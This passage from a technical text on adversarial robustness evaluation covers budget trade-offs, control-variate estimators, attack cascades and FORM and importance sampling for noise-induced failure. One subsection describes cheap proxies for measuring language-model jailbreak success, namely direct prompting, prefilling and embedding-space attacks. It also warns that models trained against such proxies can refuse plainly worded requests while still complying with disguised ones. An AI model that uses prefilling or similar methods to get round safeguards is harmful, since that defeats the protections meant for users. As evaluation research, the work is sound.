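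| Trained with random alterations | 5 × 5 | 0.22 | 0.303 | 0.305 | 36% |
| Trained with random alterations | 1,024 × 500 | 32.5 | 0.161 | 0.305 | 17% |
| Adversarially trained | 1,024 × 500 | 31.3 | 0.402 | 1.78 | 14% |

Even with the setting that used the most computation, CLEVER was wrong on 14% to 17% of images. The real error rate could be higher, because scores between the boundary distance and the attack distance are also wrong, and this test cannot detect them.

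The L∞ results were worse for the network trained with random alterations. The CLEVER score was too high on 54% of images, and its mean of 0.0128 was above the mean attack distance of 0.0102. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training with random noise made the network smooth at the kind of points CLEVER samples.

They also propose using each image's attack distance as the sampling radius, so that fewer samples are wasted. This could make the slope estimate more relevant. But the score can never exceed the radius, which would now be the attack distance, so every visible error would disappear even if the scores were still too high.

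Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and an attack distance may mean that a better attack exists. On the adversarially trained network above, the mean attack distance is more than four times the mean score. Weak attacks could cause this gap, but so could a steep slope somewhere in the sampling ball that no short path to the boundary follows. Telling the two explanations apart requires either a better attack or a certificate that holds with certainty.

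## Dividing a compute budget between more inputs and stronger attacks

Attacks that pass the checks in the previous section often need hundreds or thousands of passes through the model per input. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between accurate distances for a few inputs and rougher distances for many. The better choice depends on the attack's bias, how much the distances vary between inputs, and the size of the budget.

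### Squared bias plus sampling variance

Suppose an evaluator attacks n random inputs and averages the distances. The error of that average has two parts:

estimate − true mean = (estimate − mean attack distance) + (mean attack distance − true mean)

The mean attack distance is the average that the attack would give over all the data. The first bracket is the sampling error, which changes from sample to sample and averages to zero. The second is the attack bias b, which is the same for every sample. If we square the sum and average over samples, the cross term vanishes, because it is a constant times a quantity that averages to zero. The mean squared error is therefore

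MSE = b² + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the attack distances. If the attack costs c passes per input, a budget of B passes pays for n = B/c inputs, so

MSE = b² + σ²c/B

A larger budget shrinks only the second term. A stronger attack shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

In the following invented example, the true mean distance is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.5 for every attack, and the budget is 100,000 passes. The total error is the square root of the MSE.

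| Attack | Cost per input | Inputs | Bias | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.300 |
| Medium | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Strong | 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.054 |

The cheap attack gives a mean of about 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.01. The true mean is far outside this interval because the interval is computed from the sample and covers only sampling error. A hundred times the budget would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.001 but leave the total error at 0.300.

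Bias and sampling error are equal when n = σ²/b², which is about 3 inputs for the cheap attack, 100 for the medium one and 625 for the strong one. Beyond that number, bias is the larger part of the error, and extra inputs help less and less.

### When a stronger attack is worth its cost

Let the cheap attack have bias b_c and cost c_c, and the strong attack bias b_s and cost c_s. Setting their mean squared errors equal gives the break-even budget. The strong attack is better when

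B > σ²(c_s − c_c) / (b_c² − b_s²)

In the example, the medium attack overtakes the cheap one at 257 passes, enough for only two or three inputs. The strong attack overtakes the medium one at about 107,000 passes, just above the budget in the table. The next table gives the total error at three budgets.

| Budget | Cheap | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.071 | 0.159 |
| 100,000 | 0.300 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
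| 1,000,000 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

In practice the evaluator doesn't know either bias. But running both attacks on the same few inputs gives an estimate of their difference, Δ = b_c − b_s, because the true distances cancel. Since b_c² − b_s² = Δ(b_c + b_s), and neither bias is negative, b_c² − b_s² is at least Δ². The strong attack is therefore certainly better when

B > σ²(c_s − c_c) / Δ²

For the cheap and strong attacks in the example, Δ is 0.28 and this budget is about 3,200 passes, close to the exact break-even of 2,800. For the medium and strong attacks, Δ is 0.03 and the condition requires 250,000 passes, more than twice the exact break-even. Under this condition, the switch to the strong attack can therefore come too late, but not too early unless Δ or σ is misestimated.

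Published measurements show how much the break-even can vary between attacks that use the same amount of compute. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared AutoAttack with single attacks of 100 steps. One was their own Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which raises the highest wrong-class probability relative to the probability of the correct class. The table covers Swin-B, an adversarially trained ImageNet network, at an L∞ perturbation size of 4/255. The running times are for the same network on 10,000 images sampled from another collection.

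| Attack | Robust accuracy | Seconds for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 57.26% | 766 |
| PMA | 54.41% | 718 |
| AutoAttack | 54.30% | 22,328 |

For robust accuracy R, the variance σ² is R(1 − R), here about 0.25. If AutoAttack had no bias, it would be a better use of time than PGD once the budget covered AutoAttack on about 270 images, but better than PMA only once the budget covered about 200,000. PGD and PMA take almost the same time, so this difference comes from their biases of 2.96 and 0.11 points.

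The second figure is sensitive to the true robust accuracy, which nobody knows. Combining PMA with another attack gave a robust accuracy of 54.24%. If that were the true value, AutoAttack would overtake PMA at about 95,000 images. Either number is larger than most test sets, so for this network an evaluator with limited time should run PMA on more images.

The formula changes if the evaluator wants to estimate the difference in robustness between two models, A and B, tested on the same inputs. The bias term becomes (b_A − b_B)², and the variance term uses the standard deviation of the per-input differences. If the attack that uses the least compute has the same bias on both models, its bias term is zero and it gives the lowest error at any budget, unless its per-input differences are much noisier. But even a small difference between the biases matters in a large sample. With biases of 0.30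 and 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the per-input differences, the bias term exceeds the variance term after 100 inputs.

### The best number of steps

An iterative attack offers a range of costs. Suppose its bias falls as a power of the number of steps k, so that b = A/k^p, and each step takes two passes. Then

MSE = A²/k^(2p) + 2σ²k/B

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

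k^(2p+1) = pA²B/σ²

At this k, the sampling variance is 2p times the squared bias. So if doubling the steps halves the bias (p = 1), the evaluator should stop adding steps once the sampling error reaches about 1.4 times the bias.

In another invented example, A = 1, p = 1, σ = 0.5 and the budget is 100,000 passes. The best number of steps is 74, which leaves room for about 680 inputs. The bias is then 0.014, the sampling error 0.019 and the total error 0.024. Taking twice as many steps raises the total error by 19%, and taking half as many raises it by 29%. A rough guess at the best number is therefore good enough, and it is safer to guess too high than too low.

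With p = 1, the best number of steps grows as the cube root of the budget. Eight times the budget allows twice as many steps on four times as many inputs, which halves the total error. When the bias falls more slowly, so does the total error. With p = 0.5, halving the total error takes sixteen times the budget.

For many attacks, the bias levels off well above zero as the attack gets more compute, because some runs settle on a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. In Marro and Lombardi's tests on small CIFAR-10 networks, for example, PGD's average overestimate was almost the same in the strong setting as in the balanced one.

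If the bias in the example has such a floor at 0.03, so that b = 0.03 + 1/k, the best number of steps at 100,000 passes rises to about 123 and the total error rises to 0.045. The best number of steps rises because the bias is now larger, and subtracting a given amount from a larger number lowers its square by more. Eight times the budget reduces the total error only to 0.036, and no budget can reduce it below 0.03. To get below the floor, an evaluator needs another attack or a different kind of starting point.

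The size of the test set also limits the choice. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 10-pass attack in the first example covers all of them with 100,000 passes. With a budget of a million passes, an evaluator can use 100 passes on every image, and an attack that uses fewer would leave part of the budget unused. In general, if the budget is B passes and the test set has N inputs, the attack should use at least B/N passes per input.

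The best way to divide the budget also depends on which mean is being estimated. If it is the mean distance over a benchmark's own N test inputs, attacking n of them gives a sampling variance of approximately (1 − n/N)σ²/n. This reaches zero when the attack covers the whole set, leaving only bias. If it is the mean over the wider population that the images represent, 10,000 images whose distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 still leave a sampling error of 0.005, and reducing the bias far below that would hardly improve the estimate.

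### Correcting a cheap attack with a small strong sample

The evaluator can also use both attacks in one estimate. Let C be the cheap attack's distance on an input and S the strong attack's distance. The evaluator runs the cheap attack on N inputs, runs both attacks on a random sample of m inputs, and computes

estimate = (mean of C over N inputs) − (mean of C − S over m inputs)

The large sample gives a precise mean for the cheap attack, and the small sample gives an estimate of how much to subtract from it. On average, the result is mean(C) − [mean(C) − mean(S)], which equals mean(S). With the biases from the first example, that is 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02. The estimator is therefore unbiased for the strong attack's mean, but it keeps that attack's bias of 0.02 relative to the true mean of 1.0.

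The estimate is precise because the two attacks usually agree about which inputs are fragile, so C − S varies much less than S. If the two samples are separate, the variance is

σ_C²/N + σ_D²/m

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cheap distances and σ_D that of the differences. Suppose that σ_C = 0.6, σ_D = 0.2, N = 10,000 and m = 100. The standard error is √(0.000036 + 0.0004), or 0.021. With costs of 10 and 1,000 passes, the two attacks take 100,000 passes each. The strong attack alone could cover 200 inputs for the same 200,000 passes, with a standard error of 0.5/√200, or 0.035. It would need about 570 inputs to match the combined estimate.

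(Separate samples would cost another 1,000 passes for the cheap attack on the 100 paired inputs. Drawing the 100 from the 10,000 avoids this and changes the standard error by less than 0.001.)

The total error, including the strong attack's bias of 0.02, is 0.029 for the combined estimate and 0.041 for the strong attack alone. The medium attack's total error would be 0.051 with the same budget.

An even split of the passes is not the best one. Minimising the variance for a fixed cost gives

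N/m = (σ_C/σ_D) · √(c_s/c_c)

which is 30 in this example. About 4,600 cheap runs and 154 strong ones cost the same 200,000 passes and reduce the standard error to 0.018.

The correction is valid only if the m inputs are a random sample. An evaluator who picks inputs where the cheap attack's result looks suspicious will subtract too much. A small random sample can also miss rare large errors. If the cheap attack makes large errors on 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. When that happens, the estimate is too high and its standard error is underestimated.

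When the cheap attack fails, the evaluator can substitute any fixed number for the missing distance, provided that the same number appears in both terms, because it cancels on average. A badly chosen number only increases the variance. If the strong attack fails, the evaluator still has to use the search limit or another valid upper bound.

### Control variates and multifidelity methods

The combined estimator is a special case of an older statistical method, control variates. This method improves an estimate by subtracting a multiple of a correlated quantity whose average is zero. Here that quantity is the cheap attack's mean over the m inputs minus its mean over the N inputs. With a coefficient β, the estimate becomes

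(mean of S over m) − β · [(mean of C over m) − (mean of C over N)]

The simple version has β = 1. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the best coefficient for the general method as a covariance divided by a variance, and shows that this coefficient reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the control. With attacks, ρ is the correlation between C and S, and the variance approaches this limit as N becomes very large.

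In the example, the three standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.95. The best coefficient β is about 0.78, which lowers the standard error from 0.021 to 0.016 with the same 10,000 cheap and 100 strong runs. In practice the evaluator has to estimate β, and doing so from the same 100 pairs adds a small error.

A cheap attack can therefore be badly biased and still be useful here, because only its correlation with the strong attack matters. For example, suppose an evaluator ran Marro and Lombardi's exact solver on 100 of their 2,269 CIFAR-10 images and a cheaper method on all of them. The last column gives an estimate of how many solver runs would be needed to reach the same precision without the cheaper method. The estimate uses the average R² across their nine small networks. For a straight-line fit, R² is the squared correlation.

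| Cheaper method | Average overestimate | R² with exact distance | Equivalent solver runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6% | 0.989 | 1,830 |
| Uniform noise | 1,207% | 0.910 | 770 |
| FGSM with a search over ε | 32% | 0.847 | 525 |
| Brendel–Bethge, strong setting | 509% | 0.174 | 120 |

Uniform noise gives distances thirteen times too large, but it would improve the estimate more than FGSM would. It needs a coefficient well below 1, because with β = 1 its large distances would make the correction far too large. Since the compute-intensive method here is exact, the estimate would be unbiased for the true mean distance. But exact solvers work only on small networks, and they sometimes fail. If they fail more often on some kinds of image than on others, the sample of 100 is no longer random.

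Engineers use the same idea to combine detailed and simplified simulations, which they call high-fidelity and low-fidelity models. According to *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026), replacing the high-fidelity model with a low-fidelity one reduces variance but adds bias, whereas a control variate reduces variance without that bias. Several low-fidelity models can form a chain of corrections. For example, if M is the medium attack's distance, the strong attack's mean distance equals mean(C) + mean(M − C) + mean(S − M). The evaluator can estimate each term from its own sample, with the fewest inputs for the last.

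*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) lists stopping an iterative solver early as one way to make a low-fidelity model. An adversarial attack can also be stopped early. If a 1,000-step run records its best distance after 20 steps, it provides both the cheap and the strong result for that input, without a separate 20-step run. This works only if the first 20 steps are the same as in a 20-step run, which is not true of attacks that adjust their step length to the planned number of steps.

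Multifidelity Monte Carlo chooses the sample sizes by weighing each model's cost against its correlation with the expensive one, as *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) describes. For two attacks with the best coefficient and the best split, the variance relative to the strong attack alone at equal cost is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_c/c_s))²

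With a correlation of 0.95 and a cheap attack that uses a hundredth of the strong attack's compute, combining the two gives 0.17 times the variance of using the strong attack alone on the same budget. This puts the standard error in the example at 0.014. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.84, a small gain for the extra work. If the cheap attack also uses a tenth of the strong attack's compute instead of a hundredth, the ratio is 1.05, and the strong attack alone is the better choice.

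Prediction-powered inference applies the same correction to a machine-learning model's predictions. It averages the predictions over many unlabelled examples, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on a few examples that people have labelled. The predictions correspond to the cheap attack and the human labels to the strong one.

A limited search found no published robustness evaluation that combines low-compute and strong adversarial attacks in this way. The nearest match was *Sim2Val* (2025), which pairs real-world tests with results from a surrogate, such as a simulator, and adds more surrogate results to narrow the confidence interval.

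Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a collection of a million web images, and ran PMA on all of it for five ImageNet networks. AutoAttack would have taken months, so they ran it on a random 10,000 of the images. It left 16.3% to 17.6% of predictions unchanged, with a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points. On the same 10,000 images, PMA's figures were 0.1 to 0.8 points higher. They did not combine the two sets of results. If AutoAttack changed every prediction that PMA changed, using the small sample to correct the PMA result on the full million would have reduced the standard error to between 0.05 and 0.1 points, with no further attacks.

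In the same experiment, PGD with cross-entropy gave a narrow interval around a wrong value. On the million images, PMA found 3.6 to 11.9 points more label changes than PGD did, so PGD overestimated robustness by at least that much. The standard error of the PGD result was only about 0.04 points.

Xie and colleagues also found that the share of unchanged predictions fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on CC1M. This drop must come from the different kind of image, though they attribute it to the larger scale of the evaluation. A larger random sample does not change the expected result, and the 10,000-image sample gave almost the same low figures as the full million.

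### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap attack on every input and the strong attack only on the inputs that the cheap one failed to break. Peherstorfer and colleagues call this strategy filtering, and they call combining the outputs, as in the estimator above, fusion. For robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size ε, a cascade gives the same result as running both attacks on every input, because a single label change within ε is enough to show that an input is not robust.

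If r is the share of inputs that survive the cheap attack, the average cost per input falls from c_s to

c_c + r·c_s

Suppose the first attack takes 200 passes per input and the strong attack takes 8,000. On a fragile model where 2% of inputs survive the first attack, the cascade uses 360 passes per input, which saves more than 95%. On a robust model where 60% survive, it uses 5,000 passes and saves less than 40%. Cascades therefore help least on robust models, where a strong attack is most necessary.

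AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that, on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 61.74%, its targeted version left it at 59.54%, and all four attacks together left it at 59.53%. About 60% of the images therefore went through every attack, and the last two attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.01 points. Across the ten CIFAR-10 networks at the top of the paper's comparison, robust accuracy under all four attacks was at most 0.24 points lower than under targeted Auto-PGD alone.

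A random sample can reduce the cost of the later stages. Instead of attacking every survivor, the evaluator runs the strong attack on m random survivors and multiplies r by the share q of them that survive again. The product r·q estimates the robust accuracy under both attacks. Its variance is approximately

q²r(1 − r)/N + r²q(1 − q)/m

In an invented example with 10,000 inputs, 60% survive the cheap attack and five sixths of those survive the strong one, so robust accuracy is 50%. With the pass counts per input given above, the full cascade takes 50 million passes and has a standard error of 0.5 points. Running the strong attack on only 600 of the survivors takes 6.8 million passes and has a standard error of 1.0 point. Using the same 6.8 million passes for the strong attack alone would cover 850 inputs and give a standard error of 1.7 points.

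A cascade is harder to apply to mean distances. If the cheap attack breaks an input at a distance of 0.9, a smaller perturbation may also change its label, and skipping the strong attack would then leave the estimated mean too high. The evaluator can skip the strong attack on inputs where the distance found by the cheap attack is below the smallest perturbation size of interest. But the combined estimator is better for estimating the mean because it also corrects the distances of broken inputs.

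*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) extends the ordinary cascade by also dropping inputs that seem hard to attack and spending the saved iterations on the others. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, because each dropped input counts as robust. But the bias is concentrated on the dropped inputs, so a change that affects only those inputs could go unnoticed.

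### Dividing the passes for one input

An evaluator who has chosen a compute budget per input still has to divide it among attacks. Scionis and colleagues do this with a greedy algorithm that starts with no passes for any attack. In each round, it computes the gain per extra pass for each possible increase in a single attack's passes, where the gain is how much closer the pool of attacks comes to the best known distances on a set of models. It makes the increase with the highest gain per pass and repeats until the budget runs out.

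Suppose the first 200 passes of an attack raise the pool's score by 0.90 and the full 1,000 would raise it by 0.95. The algorithm adds the first 200 passes on their own, because they raise the score by 0.0045 per pass, compared with 0.00095 for the full 1,000. The other 800 would raise it by only about 0.00006 per pass, so the algorithm adds them only if no other attack would raise it by more per pass. Some attacks in the final pools had just 100 to 200 passes out of a maximum of 1,000, because running them longer rarely found smaller perturbations.

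Scionis and colleagues tested the pools on 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the allowances. In L2, the pools matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models with 4,000 passes per input, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at a single perturbation size. In L1, the pools matched or beat it on 8 models with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. In L∞, they did so on up to 10.

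These results compare attacks on a fixed set of inputs. If the total budget is fixed instead, going from 4,000 to 12,000 passes per input cuts the number of inputs to a third and increases the sampling error by 73%. By the break-even condition, the larger pool is worthwhile only if it removes enough bias to offset the added sampling error, or if the evaluator can already cover the whole test set.

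Dividing passes among restarts can make an attack weaker. Xie and colleagues kept PMA's total at 100 steps and split it into one, two or five runs. One long run was best on all six networks they tested, and five short runs left robust accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than one long run did. Restarts sample more end points, but at this budget each run was apparently too short to find the strongest attack it could reach from its starting point.

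PMA's loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of two cross-entropy losses, one that pushes away from the correct class and one that pulls towards the most probable wrong class. Of the attack's 100 steps, the first 25 use only one of the two probabilities, to find a good starting point, and the other 75 use the full loss.

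On 29 of the most robust published networks, PMA's robust accuracy was at most 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and PMA took about 3% as long to run. PMA+, which adds targeted Auto-PGD, gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all 29 and took 25% as long. But all these networks were adversarially trained. On a network with very large scores, PMA's loss could saturate just as cross-entropy does, because both terms of its gradient vanish when the probabilities round to zero and one.

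To test a larger pool, Xie and colleagues added 16 attacks to PMA, one after another, on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of them, the full pool's robustness estimate was at most 0.08 points below that of PMA+. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is nearly 0.5 points, so these gains are too small to matter when estimating robustness in the wider population.

The tenth network had an unusual design that mixed several classifiers. The larger pool of attacks lowered its robust accuracy by another 0.84 points, from 67.91% to 67.07%, which moved it from third to fifth place among the ten. The small average gain from extra attacks therefore did not reflect the much larger bias for this network.

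Xie and colleagues also compared PMA with the adaptive method that drops hard inputs, using 100 steps for each on seven CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was 0.5 to 1.4 points lower under PMA on five of them. The adaptive method has identical figures for the other two networks, which suggests a copying error. The comparison may be unfair to the adaptive method, since 100 steps leave it few iterations to move from hard inputs to easier ones.

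### Cheap proxies for language models

Attacks on language models take far more compute than attacks on image classifiers, because they search over text for a prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) asked in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* whether a test that uses little compute can predict the result of such a search. Their strong attack combined six methods and tried 727 versions of each harmful request, counting a success if any version worked. It took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 processor, or about 144 hours for all 300 requests on one model.

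They compared three cheap proxies on 33 open models of mostly fewer than ten billion parameters:

- Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged, which takes about one second.
- Prefilling also takes about one second and starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement.
- An embedding-space attack takes about five seconds and uses gradients to change the numbers that represent the text inside the model.

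Direct prompting usually succeeded on less than 5% of requests unless the strong attack succeeded almost every time, so it badly underestimates vulnerability to a determined attacker. But it was the best of the three proxies at ranking models from different families. Its rank correlation with the strong attack was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. Kendall's τ was 0.83, so direct prompting put about 8% of model pairs in the wrong order (ignoring ties).

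Sampling error matters more for a proxy with a low success rate. If direct prompting works on 1% of requests, a test with 20 requests has an 82% chance of finding no successes, and several different models will appear equally safe. With 300 requests, that chance is 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting ranked models better than the other proxies did only with about 50 or more requests. More robust models will need larger samples.

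Their correlations are across models, but the combined estimator needs a correlation across inputs on one model. A good ranking of 33 models therefore doesn't show that direct prompting would work as the cheap attack. To find out, the evaluator would have to run both attacks on the same requests and measure the correlation.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that differences in attack success rates are often weak evidence of relative safety. What a success rate estimates depends on which attacks the evaluator considers and what counts as a success. Scoring one answer to an unchanged request measures something different from scoring the best of 727 attempts, even with the same judge. A proxy for the strong attack is useful only as long as the relationship between their results stays the same.

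Beyer and colleagues suggest using proxies to choose among versions of a model during safety training. On one Llama model, direct prompting did well at ranking versions with different amounts of training. The risk is greater if developers train against the proxy. A model can learn to refuse plainly worded requests while still complying with disguised ones, much as training on single-step attacks can produce image classifiers that resist only those attacks.

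## Attack strength in estimates of failure under random noise

Sensors, compression and transmission all add errors to a classifier's inputs that no attacker chose. Someone evaluating a self-driving car, for example, may want to know how often this noise changes a prediction. An attack can make the probability of such a failure far easier to estimate by searching for the nearest boundary point, because failures are most likely in that direction. But an attack that overestimates the distance to the boundary by 20% can lead to an estimate forty times too small.

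### Failure probability and boundary distance

Suppose the noise adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to every input value. The failure probability at x is

p(x) = P( f(x + σZ) ≠ f(x) )

where Z is a list of independent standard normal values. It helps to measure distances in noise units, which means dividing the L2 distance by σ. With σ = 0.05, a boundary distance of 0.2 is b = 4 noise units.

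For a two-class linear classifier, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. That component has a standard normal distribution, so p = Φ(−b), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −b. For b = 4, p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of √3072, or about 55 noise units. At b = 4, the noise is almost 14 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, yet it changes the label only about three times in 100,000. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) cites theory and experiments showing that the ratio of the two lengths grows as the square root of the number of input values.

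For a network with a curved boundary, the distance alone does not determine the failure probability. Take three models whose nearest label change is 4 noise units away:

- If the label changes everywhere beyond a flat boundary, p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.
- If it changes only in a flat layer 0.01 units thick, p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.
- If it changes beyond 4 units in both directions along each of 100 input values, p is 6.3 × 10⁻³.

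Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object to measuring robustness by boundary distance because it conveys little about how common failures are. They accept that it may be the better measure when an effective adversary is searching for the closest failure.

The mean distance over a dataset also does not determine the mean failure probability. If two inputs are 2 and 6 noise units from flat boundaries, their mean distance is 4, but their mean failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻², about 360 times Φ(−4). Nearly all of that probability comes from the closer input. As Tit and colleagues point out, a few fragile inputs dominate the failure probability of a whole dataset, which makes it large enough to estimate by plain sampling. Plain sampling is difficult for a single input where failures are rare.

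### Why plain sampling fails for rare events

The obvious estimate of p is the share of n noisy copies whose label changes. Its standard error, relative to p, is

√((1 − p)/(np))

For a relative error of 10%, the number of samples n must be about 100/p, where p is the failure probability. *Failure domain analysis using Sliced-Normal distributions* (Hammond, Crespo and Montomoli, 2023) gives the example of a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, which requires 100 million samples. At p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, one input requires about 3 million forward passes. At p = 10⁻¹², it requires 10¹⁴, which would take about 300 years at 10,000 images per second.

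Checking that p is below a limit takes fewer samples than measuring it. If none of n noisy copies fails, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3 million copies without a failure support a limit of 10⁻⁶. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) also tests p against a limit, counting a network as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. Its splitting method (described below) generates rare failures and has proven guarantees that hold for finite samples.

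### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers faced the same problem long before neural networks, because a bridge should also fail very rarely. Their first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces most of the sampling with a search:

1. Express the noise in standard normal values.
2. Find the failure point nearest to the origin, where the noise is zero. Normal noise is densest near the origin, so this is also the most probable failure point.
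3. Let b be its distance from the origin.
4. Replace the true boundary with a flat one through that point, at right angles to the line from the origin, and estimate p as Φ(−b).

For independent normal noise of equal size on every value, the second step is the task of a minimum-norm L2 attack, and b is the boundary distance divided by σ. Other kinds of noise need a conversion. For uniform noise between −ε and ε, Tit and colleagues use the formula ε(2Φ(z) − 1), where z is a standard normal value. A change of 0.9ε then corresponds to 1.64 noise units, 0.99ε to 2.58, and the full ε to infinity. The attack must minimise the distance in these units, so an ordinary L2 or L∞ attack may return the wrong point.

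FORM is exact for a flat boundary. According to Hammond and colleagues, it also gives reasonable results when the failure region is approximately one whole side of a flat surface, or when there is a single failure condition and p is small. Both cases require the search to find the true nearest point, which Hammond and colleagues call far from certain in high-dimensional problems.

### How a distance error becomes a probability error

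The normal distribution falls off so steeply that a small error in the distance causes a large error in the estimated failure probability. Suppose the true distance is 4.0 noise units, so that p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the attack returns 4.8. FORM then gives Φ(−4.8) = 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, so overestimating the distance by 20% makes the estimated risk too low by a factor of 40.

The table shows this factor for a flat boundary at other distances and attack errors.

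| True distance | True p | Distance 2% too large | 10% too large | 20% too large | 40% too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 | 5.9 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 | 48 | 3,300 | 44 million |

If L2 errors resemble the L∞ errors that Marro and Lombardi measured on small networks, a pool of attacks, whose distances are 2% to 5% too high, keeps FORM within a small factor of the true failure probability for all but the rarest failures. FGSM, whose distances are 32% to 44% too high, is useless for anything rarer than a few per cent. The table also shows that attack errors distort FORM's estimates most at the safest inputs, where plain sampling is impossible and FORM is most attractive.

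The estimate is just as sensitive to the assumed noise level. If an evaluator assumes a σ that is 20% too small, a distance of 4 standard deviations is measured as 5, and the estimated failure probability falls by a factor of 110.

A weak attack can only lower the FORM estimate, but FORM can be wrong even with a perfect attack. The curved boundary from the earlier sections, x₁ + 2x₂² = 1, shows both errors. With σ = 0.165, its two nearest points, (0.25, ±0.612), are 4 noise units from the origin, and numerical integration gives p = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. FORM uses one of the two points and gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the integrated value. Adding the same amount for the other point gives 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the curvature at the two points accounts for the remaining difference. A single-step attack from the origin returns a distance of 1.00, or 6.05 noise units. FORM then gives 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than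 90,000 times too low.

The second-order reliability method (SORM) corrects for the boundary's curvature. In its simplest form, it multiplies Φ(−b) by 1/√(1 − bκ) for every direction along the boundary, where κ is the curvature towards the input in that direction, measured in noise units. The example has one such direction and a factor of 1.08, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 such directions. If bκ were only 0.001 in each, too little to notice in any single direction, the failure probability would be 4.6 times the FORM estimate.

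### Importance sampling around an attack's point

Importance sampling also starts from an attack's failure point, but it checks the region around that point with real samples. Let a be the point in noise units. The method draws n samples from a proposal, here a normal distribution with the same spread as the noise but centred on a. Near a flat boundary, about half of these samples fail. Each failing sample z then receives a weight that corrects for how much more often the proposal produces it than the noise does:

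w(z) = (density of the noise at z)/(density of the proposal at z) = exp(‖a‖²/2 − a·z)

The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failing samples, divided by n. To see that it is unbiased, write φ for the density of the noise and q for that of the proposal. The average of one sample's contribution is

∫ 1{z fails} · (φ(z)/q(z)) · q(z) dz = ∫ 1{z fails} · φ(z) dz = p

The proposal density cancels, so this holds for any a, including a point from a very weak attack. The only condition, given by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, is that the proposal can produce every failure the noise can. A normal distribution always meets this condition.

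With a flat boundary at b = 4 and the proposal centred on the nearest failure point, about 450 samples give a relative error of 10%, compared with 3 million for plain sampling. At a failure probability of p = 10⁻¹², a proposal centred this way needs only about 810 samples for the same relative error.

The number of samples needed depends on the quality of the point, and here the direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose the attack again gives a distance of 4.8 instead of 4.0.

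If the attack overshoots and finds a point directly beyond the nearest failure point, importance sampling needs about 590 samples instead of 450. Its weights correct for the overshoot, whereas FORM would be wrong by a factor of 40.

If the point instead lies on the boundary but 2.65 units to the side of the nearest boundary point, importance sampling needs about 630,000 samples. A sideways error of s units multiplies the mean squared weight of the failing samples by e^(s²). At 2.65 units, half of the expected total comes from failing samples on the far side of the nearest point, which make up only 0.2% of the draws. A run of 100 samples misses all of them 82% of the time, and the runs that miss them average half the true value. Most runs therefore give estimates that are too low, and a few very high estimates balance them. Tit and colleagues describe this pattern as well known in rare-event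 estimation and attribute it to a long tail of large values.

Sideways errors are the usual kind, because an attack can remove overshoot with a line search but cannot easily detect that a nearer boundary point exists. They also grow with the number of input values. An error of 0.05 noise units in every value of a CIFAR-10 image adds up to 2.8 units, which is worse than in the example. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input for ImageNet networks, it adds up to 19 units, so e^(s²) is about 10¹⁶³.

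### When the attack misses a second failure region

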